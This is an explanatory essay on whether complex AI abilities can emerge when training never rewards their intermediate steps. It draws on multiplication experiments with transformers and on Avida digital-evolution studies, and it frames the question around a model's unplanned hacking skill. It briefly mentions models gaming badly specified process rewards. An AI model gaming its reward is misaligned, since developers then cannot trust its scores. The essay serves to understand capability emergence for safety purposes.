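# Can complex AI capabilities appear without their intermediate steps ever being rewarded?

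## What it means for a step to be rewarded

Developers train modern AI systems with a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system, called its weights, guided by a score. Systems trained this way often gain abilities that nobody scored directly. It is unclear whether a system can acquire a complex ability if training never rewarded the steps that lead to it and, if so, whether the ability would appear suddenly.

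The question matters for safety because developers rarely set out to train dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, so they may neither reward nor watch for the steps towards them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the researcher Beren (2026) suspects that Anthropic directly rewarded the model for hacking. Settling a disagreement of this kind requires first defining what a step is and what counts as rewarding one.

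### Two kinds of intermediate step

An intermediate step can be something a system does while carrying out a task, such as working out a carry in a sum. It can also be a stage in how the system acquired a capability, when a change during training produced a component that the capability would later depend on. Such a component is called a precursor.

Long multiplication has steps of both kinds. To multiply 12 by 34 on paper, a pupil multiplies pairs of digits, aligns the products in columns by place value, adds up each column and carries whatever exceeds nine. If we number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, the total of the digit products in column $k$ is

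$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

and the digit to write down is the remainder when $s_k + r_{k-1}$ is divided by ten, where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before. For 12 × 34 the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the pupil writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, and the answer is 408. A teacher who marks only the 408 has scored none of the digit products, nor the alignment, nor the carry.

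Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, ran this experiment on small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained networks to multiply two four-digit numbers in three ways. The first network saw only questions and answers. It got fewer than 1% of whole answers right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the four in the middle, and a much larger network did no better. The second network started with examples that included the written working, and the researchers deleted a little more of the working on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. It got 100% of answers right. The third network never saw written working, but the researchers also scored it on how well its internal state matched the running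 total $s_k + r_{k-1}$. It got 99% right.

The final task was the same for all three networks, which had to produce the answer with no working shown, but they learned in different ways. The network that failed did receive partial credit, because training scored each digit of the answer separately. However, it received no signal for the running total, which the middle digits depend on. The fourth digit from the right, for example, draws on ten digit products. Partial credit for the visible output can therefore leave an intermediate step needed to produce it unrewarded.

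Bai and colleagues concede that the added score was designed specifically for multiplication. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the first network's failure to the layout of the problem, because writing the symbols in a single row places digits that must be combined far apart. When the digit products are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, every operation is local and a network with 321 parameters is enough. If this is right, whether a step needs its own reward depends partly on how the learner represents the problem, not only on the task.

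### Where reward comes from

Reward, in the broad sense that covers both biology and AI, is any signal that makes a change more likely to be kept. In evolution, that signal is reproductive success. A mutation that helps an organism leave more offspring tends to spread, whether or not it later becomes useful for something else.

Most of a language model's early training is pretraining on text. At every point in a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, and moves the weight slightly that way. Reward here means lower prediction error, which is measured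 at every token.

This makes it hard to claim that training never rewarded some step. Internet text contains worked sums and explanations of security flaws, so pretraining rewards a model for predicting the carries in those sums and the text of those explanations. It does so even if nobody decided that the model should learn either one.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways of scoring. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer $y$ to a question $x$:

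$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps, $R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. An outcome reward is the special case in which every intermediate step scores zero (*Scaling of Search and Learning*, 2024).

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) gives a concrete example using school mathematics problems. Its process reward is the share of a model's intermediate calculations that match a reference solution, and its outcome reward depends only on the final number. Its mixed rewards combine the two with weights such as nine to one.

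Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a computer can check the answer, but they carry little information. Suppose a model writes a five-step solution and makes a mistake at the third step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an outcome reward penalises all five steps, whereas a process reward identifies the faulty one. Process rewards are harder to collect, and a model can more easily game them if the developer specifies them badly.

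*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer by training automatic graders and using each to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. The graders trained on individual steps chose better at every amount of training data. Checking only the final answer gives full credit to solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. These results are good evidence that step-level feedback makes better graders, but they don't show whether a model that solves problems needs such feedback.

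An outcome reward also rewards the steps of a task to some extent. When an attempt succeeds, training strengthens every choice in it, including the useless ones. The carry is therefore rewarded only when the rest of the attempt also goes well enough, and no step is rewarded before the first success.

### Four histories of a precursor

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) objected that their colleagues used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their current role and for features that were useful now but had not been built for that role. They proposed calling the second kind exaptations, whether selection had built the feature for another role or had not built it at all.

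Feathers are their best-known example. In a common scenario, which they use without endorsing it, feathers first evolved as insulation, larger feathers on the arms then helped in catching insects, and feathers were used for flight only later. Bone may likewise have begun as a store of phosphate and started to support the body much later. Their example of a feature that selection did not build for any such role comes from Darwin, who observed that the open seams in a young mammal's skull make birth easier. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams but only need to climb out of a broken egg, so Darwin attributed the seams to the laws of growth.

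A precursor may also have been harmful when it arose, a case Gould and Vrba did not classify separately. This makes four possible histories, and the table gives an example of each from learning to multiply. Only the first entry in the last column comes from an experiment; the other three are illustrations.

| History | Effect on reward when it arose | In learning to multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the target task | Raised it, by improving the target task itself | The running total, once researchers scored it |
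| Differently rewarded | Raised it, by helping with something else | Digit products picked up from times tables in ordinary text |
| Neutral | Made no difference | An internal change that altered none of the predicted digits |
| Penalised | Lowered it | A change that spoiled some digits before it helped with others |

Penalised precursors occur in experiments with self-copying computer programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) followed one line of descent through 111 steps to a complex function. Of those steps, 45 raised reproductive success, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) reports that populations ended up less fit when harmful mutations were blocked than when they were allowed.

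Much of the confusion about unrewarded abilities comes from conflating the second row of the table with the third and fourth. "Training never rewarded the steps towards hacking" might mean that training never rewarded those steps for the sake of hacking. This weak claim is true of any model that learned to read code closely because it was rewarded for fixing bugs. The sentence might instead mean that the steps earned no reward of any kind, which is a far stronger claim and needs different evidence.

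The four histories fit neural networks less neatly than they fit organisms. A mutation is a separate change that an experimenter can undo to see its effect. A gradient descent update shifts nearly all the weights at once, in whatever direction lowers the error on the current batch of examples. Training also usually has no population in which a worse variant could persist. Neutral or harmful changes can still occur, because each batch is only a sample and an update that helps with one kind of example can hurt another, but they are not necessarily as common in training as in evolution.

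### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People who call a new ability abrupt may mean that a test score jumped, that the system's internal mechanisms changed suddenly, or that one released model was much more capable than the last. One of these can happen without the others.

A score can jump because of the way it is computed. The failing multiplication network got 81% of digits right but almost no whole answers, so a test that counted only whole answers would have scored it about the same as a network that had learned nothing about multiplication. If the network had then improved on the middle digits, its score on that test would have stayed near zero for most of the improvement and then risen sharply.

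A jump in mechanism means that the parts that produce the behaviour came together quickly. Barrick and Lenski (2013), in *Genome dynamics during experimental evolution*, separate the two questions for living things: whether an organism's traits change gradually or suddenly, and how those changes relate to the rate of change in its genome. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed, the complex function appeared suddenly, with a single mutation, but it relied on more than two dozen earlier ones.

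The public mostly sees the difference between one release and the next. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks. An earlier checkpoint of the same model (a copy saved during development) performed very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A large jump between releases is therefore compatible with more gradual improvement inside the company, where developers can test the versions in between.

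### The arithmetic of many steps

Simple probability explains why scores on long tasks can rise so sharply. Suppose a task needs $k$ steps, the system gets each one right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^k$. For a task of ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average attempts per success |
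|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 1.1 |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.7 is a large improvement in the underlying skill, but it barely changes the overall success rate in the middle column, whereas the smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles it. The last column matters for training because it gives the average number of attempts a system needs to earn one outcome reward. At 0.5 per step, a developer can feasibly wait for a reward, but at 0.1 rewards are too rare to be of practical use.

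*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length and finds that the chance of success drops to $s$ after $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so the manageable length grows roughly tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same law in terms of the error rate $\varepsilon = 1 - p$. The chance of success over $N$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$.

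Real systems violate these assumptions in ways that can make $p^k$ too high or too low. It was too high when Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum, even though the models were given the plan and all the facts they needed. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

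*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. Multiplying the pass rates on the separate parts underestimated the pass rates on the longest chains by 33 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect the design of the chains, since the parts had few links between them and efficient runs needed fewer calls than the nominal number of parts.

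Correcting errors along the way changes the odds of success even more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system in which many agents work on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle one move at a time and vote on each move. Without correction, a system would need an error rate below about seven in ten million per move to have an even chance of making a million moves without a mistake. The formula is best treated as a baseline. A departure from it suggests that the steps are not independent or that something is repairing mistakes.

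The steps discussed so far are steps within a task. The same arithmetic also shows how much it helps to reward the steps by which a system learns. Suppose an ability needs ten components and a learner has a 0.1 probability of finding any given one per attempt. If training keeps each component once it is found, and the learner looks for them one at a time, the learner needs about 100 attempts on average. If training keeps nothing until all ten turn up together, the learner needs about ten billion. If training for other purposes has already supplied seven, the remaining three will turn up together about once in a thousand attempts, even though no step was rewarded for the sake of the final ability.

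## Digital evolution experiments that switch rewards on and off

Researchers can test this arithmetic almost directly by evolving computer programs. They choose which abilities earn a reward, let the programs evolve, and then examine the complete ancestry of any program that succeeds. Most of this work uses Avida, the software in which Lenski and colleagues followed their 111-step lineage.

### How Avida works

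An Avida experiment starts with identical short programs that can only copy themselves. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome made of a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. It runs on its own simulated processor, which has a few storage slots for 32-digit binary numbers. It reproduces by copying its genome one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. In the experiments by Lenski and colleagues, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another one, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For the starting genome of 50 instructions, this averages 0.225 mutations per offspring.

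The programs live on a grid with room for 3,600 of them. A new program takes over its parent's cell or a neighbouring one, and whatever occupied that cell dies, so programs that copy themselves quickly displace slower ones. Speed depends on processing time. Every program receives a basic allowance in proportion to its length, and the software multiplies that allowance if the program computes certain logic functions. A program's fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, is

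$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\text{genome length} \times \text{product of all rewards}}{\text{instructions executed per offspring}}$$

The researchers set the rewards for the functions, but a mutation's value depends on its effect on the program that carries it.

The logic functions work on binary numbers digit by digit. The hardest of them, EQU (short for "equals"), outputs 1 wherever two input numbers agree and 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set contains only one logic operation, nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Programs have to build every other function out of it. For EQU, five nand operations are enough:

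$$m = x \text{ nand } y, \quad p = x \text{ nand } m, \quad q = y \text{ nand } m, \quad d = p \text{ nand } q, \quad \text{EQU} = d \text{ nand } d$$

The value $d$ is 1 where the inputs differ, and the last operation flips it. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, then $m$ is 1, $p$ is 0, $q$ is 1, $d$ is 1 and the output is 0. Lenski and colleagues searched exhaustively and found no way to compute EQU with fewer than five operations. No other function of one or two inputs needs that many. The program must also read the numbers in, keep the intermediate results in the right slots and send the answer out. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

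| Fewest nand operations | Functions | Processing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR_N | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND_N | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

A program can earn each reward only once in its life, and only if all 32 digits of the output are correct. Some of the intermediate values in computing EQU also earn rewards. In the derivation above, $m$ is the NAND function and $d$ is XOR, so outputting $m$ doubles a program's processing time and outputting $d$ multiplies it by 16. The table therefore rewards intermediate steps towards EQU, and an experimenter can remove some of those rewards.

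### Removing the rewards for simpler functions

Lenski and colleagues first let 50 populations evolve for about 16,000 generations with rewards for all nine functions. They then ran ten populations for each of the 36 ways to remove the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. Finally, they ran 50 populations while rewarding only EQU.

| Rewards in place | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
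|---|---|---|
| All nine functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 choices, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance (one-tailed p ≈ 0.08), and ten populations per choice are too few to show which functions help most.

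The zero is much more striking, because if the simpler rewards made no difference, a gap as large as that between 23 and 0 would occur less than once in 200 million such comparisons. The EQU-only populations tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations, and they each tried more genomes, about 21.5 million different ones against 12.2 million in the populations with every reward. Together they tried over a billion, which is still a negligible fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

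Zero successes in 50 runs do not prove that success is impossible. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing EQU, the chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

so the experiment rules out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 6% per run of that length. It cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would produce 50 straight failures about 60% of the time. It also gives no indication of what a run a thousand times longer would find.

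These populations come close to testing the strong form of the claim about unrewarded steps. Removing the simpler rewards made the precursors that had earned them neutral or even penalised, while EQU still carried a 32-fold reward. That reward had no effect because no program ever evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues did not test removing three to seven of the eight simpler rewards, so their results do not show how many of them EQU needs.

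### The lineage that reached EQU

In the lineage the researchers studied most closely, 13 of the 45 beneficial steps to EQU produced a logic function that the parent lacked. In six of those 13, the program lost a simpler function and gained a more complex one.

Step 110 was one of the most harmful in the whole history. It changed one instruction, which destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had the resulting genome. The next step also changed one instruction, and it produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had arisen despite it, Lenski and colleagues reversed step 110 in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer perform the function.

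Under the reward table, losing NAND halved the processing time the program received. The next mutation added a factor of 32 for EQU but also destroyed AND, which had been worth a factor of four. Together, the two mutations gave the program a fourfold advantage, leaving aside any change in copying speed.

EQU depended on far more than these two mutations. The researchers replaced each of the program's 60 instructions in turn with a blank, and 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. Eight of those 35 instructions were in the original ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, all but one of them before any program in the lineage performed EQU. At least 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program still performed. This overlap was probably larger before the program lost NAND and AND, because the test could not detect which instructions had served only those two functions. Most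 of the instructions EQU needed were therefore precursors rewarded for other functions, although a penalised precursor was also essential.

The other successful populations took very different routes to EQU. It first appeared after 51 to 721 steps. In 19 of the 23 populations it arose through a single mutation, and in the other four through two simultaneous mutations. The parents of the first EQU programs performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, but none of the eight was present in every parent. In every case several simpler functions appeared before EQU, so someone tracking only EQU would have missed these earlier changes.

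In 20 of the 23 populations, the last mutation needed for EQU would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, usually because it broke other functions. A lineage with every component but one would therefore have been unlikely to keep EQU in an environment that did not reward it.

### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

The mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those five, EQU vanished when the researchers reversed that mutation. That is too few cases to show that harmful mutations help evolution in general. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, tested this idea more directly by banning harmful mutations. Whenever a program produced a mutated offspring, Avida first ran it on a separate test processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the software either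 cancelled it or drew new mutations until it found a permitted one.

Both methods distort evolution, because cancelling leaves fewer mutations overall and redrawing produces more of every other kind, including lethal ones. Covert therefore ran five versions of the ban on harmful mutations, including some that tolerated fitness losses below 1%, with 50 populations each and about 45,000 generations per run. In all five versions, populations ended up less fit than the controls, which could have any mutation. At least one population in each version still equalled the fittest controls, so routes without harmful steps existed, but populations found them less often.

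Banning neutral mutations also lowered fitness, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of five versions. Banning both neutral and harmful mutations lowered fitness far more, and the populations barely adapted. These were the only runs in which every mutation had to bring an immediate gain to be allowed. Rewards for simpler functions made EQU reachable, but populations also needed unrewarded steps to adapt much.

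Covert next looked for the harmful mutations responsible. The lines of descent in the 50 control populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 were harmful when they arose and 626 reduced fitness by more than 1%. Of those 626, 106 became beneficial in combination with other mutations. The candidates for stepping stones were the 36 of these that were still present in the most common programs at the end.

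A mutation can survive in this way without having been necessary. For each candidate, Covert started 20 new populations from the program that first carried the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and allowed no further harmful mutations in either group. In 11 of the 36 cases, the populations that began with the harmful mutation became significantly fitter than those that began with the parent. The other 25 cases showed no significant difference. In a later plain-language account, Covert described the 11 mutations as necessary for the populations' continued evolution. That description fits six of them better than the other five, because those six allowed new functions to evolve and led to a fitness at least ten times higher. The other five brought smaller gains in copying speed.

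In one of the 36, the harmful mutation reduced fitness by 9%, and a later mutation produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold. Without the harmful mutation, the later one would have cut fitness by 99%. All 20 populations that started with the harmful mutation evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started without it did. Such replays measure what biologists call potentiation, the probability that a capability will evolve from a given starting point. When Covert started again from the parent and allowed harmful mutations, EQU evolved in 13 of 20 populations. All 13 went through a harmful step, though not always the same one.

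In another case, two mutations together produced EQU, and the first to occur was harmful in one order but neutral in the other. In 50 new runs, 21 populations reached EQU through the neutral order, 19 through the harmful order, and nine through other mutations. So a harmful step in a successful lineage may not have been necessary.

In Avida, a program with a penalised precursor copies itself more slowly than its neighbours and usually dies out within a few generations, but one of its offspring may pick up a second mutation before that happens. In the published version of the work, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert and three colleagues report that a much higher or much lower mutation rate reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Letting programs exchange parts of their genomes, as in sexual reproduction, did not reduce or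 eliminate that benefit.

### Abilities without a reward of their own

Evolution can preserve an unrewarded function if it needs the same instructions as a rewarded one. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) studied two evolved programs that could each perform EQU and several simpler functions. They evolved 100 populations from a program under each scheme of rewards and penalties. Rewards grew with the number of times a program performed a function.

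When only EQU was rewarded, 3 of the 100 populations from the first program lost the OR function. The average number of times a program performed OR in its life rose from 1 to 21. Blanking out instructions one by one showed that OR persisted because EQU needed every instruction that OR needed. An earlier study by the same researchers found that programs from these ancestors lost most of their other unrewarded functions when only EQU was rewarded.

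An unrewarded ability survived if it was part of a rewarded one, but not if it merely contained a rewarded one. When only OR earned a reward, all 100 populations lost EQU, because selection no longer preserved the extra instructions that EQU needed. The second program showed the same pattern for OR and also for AND.

Penalties gave less consistent results. When Ostrowski and colleagues rewarded EQU and reduced processing time for performing OR, every population lost OR and kept performing EQU. When they penalised AND instead, only 47 of 100 populations lost it. The other 53 kept it despite the penalty, apparently because few mutations could remove AND without damaging something more valuable. In 27 of the 46 cases that the researchers could analyse, the loss came with two mutations at once, almost 12 times as often as expected by chance.

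Penalising AND also had the unintended effect of improving EQU. The 100 populations that evolved under the penalty, including those that lost AND, performed EQU an average of 343 times per life, against 261 in populations that evolved without the penalty. They were also fitter on average when tested in an environment with no penalty. EQU improved most where AND had disappeared. All 46 mutations that removed AND were beneficial under the penalty, but 32 of them would have been harmful without it. The penalty made selection favour steps it would normally oppose, and this allowed a better version of EQU to evolve.

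Both ancestors could already perform these functions, so the study is evidence about how unrewarded abilities persist and grow, not about how they first appear. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) reports on first appearances in 20 populations run for 10,000 generations with no reward for any function. On average, 6.4 of the nine functions appeared at least once in a run, but they stayed rare. NOT, the most common, never occurred in more than 134 of the 3,600 programs, and NOR never occurred in more than eight. XOR and EQU never appeared.

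These numbers help explain the 50 failures. Simple functions do arise in Avida without reward, but they don't spread. If only eight programs in a population perform NOR, a mutation that could build on NOR can occur in only those eight. Once a reward has spread NOR to most of the population, the mutation can occur in thousands of programs.

### The charge of a rigged reward scheme

Critics from the intelligent design movement, which holds that natural selection cannot build certain complex structures, object that Avida's makers arranged the outcome. One of them, Winston Ewert, complains that the researchers deliberately chose a function that programs could build from simpler ones. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, responds to him.

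Lenski and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. Darwin's hypothesis is that complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful, so a fair test has to include simpler features that are useful. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". When they removed the rewards for those features, EQU never evolved. According to the blog post, the researchers also did not steer evolution towards one particular program. The 23 successful populations evolved 23 different ways of performing EQU, and none matched the version that the researchers had written by hand.

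This is a convincing defence of the experiment. The researchers asked whether selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are rewarded, and they found that it can. But an experiment in which the researchers set the rewards cannot show how often nature, or the training data of an AI system, provides a similar series of rewarded steps.

Nelson and Sanford object more specifically that the rewards are far too large. The smallest doubles a program's rate of reproduction, and all nine together multiply it by about 33.5 million. In laboratory experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*, by comparison, growth rates rose by around 75% over 20,000 generations. Nelson and Sanford therefore gave all nine functions the same, smaller reward and varied its size, counting a function as evolved only if at least half the population performed it at the end. When the reward raised the reproduction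 rate by 7.5% or less, no function evolved. At 25%, an average of 5.8 did, and they estimated that half of the functions would evolve at roughly 20%. Functions that had already evolved under the normal rewards also disappeared when they cut the reward to 7.5% or less.

A rough calculation suggests why small rewards failed. Suppose that a function multiplies reproduction by $1+s$ and that copying errors destroy it in a fraction $u$ of offspring. It can hold its ground only if

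$$(1+s)(1-u) > 1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{u}{1-u}$$

Nelson and Sanford used genomes of 100 instructions with an average of 0.85 mutations per generation. A function that depends on 20 of them would break in about 16% of offspring, so it would need a reward of nearly 19%. Under the settings of Lenski and colleagues, with 0.225 mutations in a genome of 50 instructions, a function of the same size would need a reward of only about 9%. The calculation ignores luck, such as a good program dying because a neighbour's offspring lands on it, which makes the required reward larger. The 20% threshold therefore reflects particular settings and is not a general minimum for rewards.

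Nelson and Sanford (2013) drew much broader conclusions in *Computational Evolution Experiments Reveal a Net Loss of Genetic Information Despite Selection*, connecting the threshold to "genetic entropy", Sanford's thesis that slightly harmful mutations accumulate until genomes decay. The participants in *Avida and Genetic Entropy*, a Peaceful Science forum thread, reject that thesis. One points out that selection often depends on how organisms compare with their rivals, so counting harmful mutations does not show whether a population is declining. Others attribute the thesis to religious motives, though such motives would have no bearing on the data. None of them disputes the measurements in Avida.

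In these runs, a function that raised reproduction by 5% was technically rewarded but fared no better than a neutral one. Whether a reward makes a difference to a precursor therefore depends on how large the reward is relative to the errors and noise in the system.

### Differences between Avida and other systems

The difficulty of EQU depends on the instruction set. If Avida's designers had included an instruction that tests whether two digits are equal, EQU would have been one of the easiest functions. Similarly, a different layout of the digits removed most of the difficulty for the multiplication networks. The result of zero out of 50 therefore reflects how hard it is to build EQU from nand operations in Avida's instruction set, and it cannot be generalized to other complex abilities.

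Avida also gives no credit for getting a function partly right. It resembles the parity problem, a standard hard problem in learning theory in which a partly correct solution scores no better than a guess. Pretraining a language model is different because the error falls a little whenever a prediction improves a little. Gradient descent also adjusts the model in a direction that reduces the error, whereas mutations in Avida are random. Both differences should make unrewarded steps less of an obstacle in pretraining than in the EQU-only populations. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is more like Avida, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

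Even there, the starting points differ. The EQU-only populations began with programs that could not perform any logic function, whereas reinforcement learning usually begins with a model that has already learned a lot from text. The program at the start of Covert's clearest case is a better comparison in this respect, because it already performed seven of the nine functions. It also carried the crucial harmful mutation, and with all the usual rewards in place, EQU evolved in all 20 populations.

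## Replay experiments that measure how likely a capability has become

Covert's replays compared the potentiation of just two programs, a mutant and its parent. Researchers can also measure potentiation along a whole lineage, by starting many new populations from each saved ancestor and counting how many acquire the capability. If $k$ of $n$ populations succeed, the estimated potentiation and its standard error are

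$$\hat{P} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{P}(1-\hat{P})}{n}}$$

With 50 populations per ancestor and a true probability near one half, the standard error of each estimate is about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two ancestors is about 10. Only large differences from one ancestor to the next are therefore strong evidence that the probability changed.

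Replay experiments are a small version of a thought experiment by Gould, who asked whether evolution would turn out the same way if someone could replay the tape of life. Gould thought nobody could ever do this. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the laboratory experiments that have since done it with microbes and digital organisms.

### A capability that programs cannot inherit

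In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (2023), Ferguson and Ofria replayed the evolution of a simple form of learning in Avida. Each program follows a path, and at every point it reads a number and must respond with the right instruction: forward, left, right, or backward to recover from a mistake. The numbers for forward and backward never change, so a genome can encode them. Avida picks the numbers for left and right at random when a program is born, and the program has to learn them along the path. A left turn always came before the first right turn, so the best strategy was to store the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treat any other unfamiliar number as "right".

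A program's score was its correct moves minus its mistakes, and its fitness was $1.25^{\text{score}}$, so each additional correct move raised fitness by 25%. Partial success was therefore rewarded, unlike in the populations that Lenski and colleagues rewarded only for EQU. Even so, only 16 of 200 populations had evolved learning after about 3,600 generations. Of the rest, 140 evolved error correction, in which programs turned the same way every time and backed up when that was wrong.

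Ferguson and Ofria replayed four lineages that had evolved learning. They first sampled every 50th step of each lineage, up to step 1,000, and started about 50 new populations from each sampled step. They then did the same for every step in the stretch where potentiation had risen most. Each new population got only as much time as had remained in the original run.

| Lineage | Step with the largest gain | Immediate effect on fitness | Potentiation | Steps until learning appeared |
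|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | None | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | 104 | Beneficial | Rose from 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | 279 | Harmful | Rose by 64 points | 26 |
| D | 548 | None | Rose by 50 points | 8 |

In every lineage, a single step raised potentiation by between 36 and 64 percentage points. In lineage C, the oddest case, the program at step 278 could already learn on some paths, using a comparison that worked only if the number for left happened to be smaller than the number for right. The next mutation replaced that comparison with a test of whether two numbers were equal. This made learning much more likely to evolve eventually, but it destroyed the program's existing ability to learn and lowered its fitness. Fitness improved greatly only at step 285, when another mutation combined with the earlier one. Testing these programs for learning would have revealed the loss of the ability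 but not the rise in potentiation that came with it.

### Lineage A, step by step

The original ancestor had an 8% chance of evolving learning, and the chance stayed near 8% for the first few hundred steps of lineage A. At step 432, a mutation added a comparison that had no effect on fitness, and the chance rose above 50%. It then drifted down to 20% by step 480.

A plausible explanation for the fall is that the program lost code that learning needed. At step 432, the program contained a section of code that, under certain conditions, kept the number for a left turn in one of its storage slots. Nothing in the program used that number yet, so mutations could break the section without reducing the program's fitness, and over the next 50 steps they did. Learning could then evolve only after the lineage had built a replacement. As in the experiments by Ostrowski and colleagues, selection did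 not protect code that no rewarded function needed.

At step 484 a mutation made one instruction in the program's main loop redundant. Fitness did not change, but potentiation jumped to 92% and stayed there in the remaining replays of that stretch. Of the mutations between then and the appearance of learning, only two changed what the program did:

- At step 516, a right turn replaced the redundant instruction. The program could now get as far as the second left turn, which raised its fitness slightly.
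- At step 525, the program began to use the comparison from step 432. It could now learn both numbers, but only if it had guessed correctly which was larger, so it succeeded half the time.

At step 537 a comparison that needed no such guess replaced the faulty one, and the program could learn on every path.

The mutation at step 484 brought no reward, but it made a sequence of rewarded improvements possible. Ordinary selection for getting further along the path then produced most of the capability. This is far easier than assembling a capability entirely from unrewarded parts.

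### How one mutation can change the odds

Ferguson and Ofria propose three explanations for jumps of this size. One is that a mutation may make learning easy to reach for the first time. In lineage D, the number of two-mutation changes that would produce learning rose from under 800 to more than 100,000 at step 548, and one single mutation could now produce it too. Another is that a mutation may increase the fitness of nearby programs that learn. In lineage A, step 484 increased the number of two-mutation routes to learning only from 2 to 9, out of about 56 million, but the programs at the end of those routes were a thousand to ten thousand times fitter than before.

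The remaining explanation is a "gateway" mutation, which opens a path towards learning while learning is still far away. In lineage B, no combination of two mutations produced learning before or after step 104. At that step, the program began executing its instructions in a different order. It escaped an endless loop and began to skip a large part of its genome. In lineage C, the number of nearby learning programs fell as potentiation rose. A researcher who tested every close variant of these two programs would have missed or misread the change.

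Four lineages are too few to show what is typical, and the researchers did not choose them at random. To save computing time, they took the three successful lineages that reached stable learning in the fewest steps and added the shortest one that passed through error correction. Picking the largest of many noisy jumps also tends to exaggerate its size.

### Fifty more lineages

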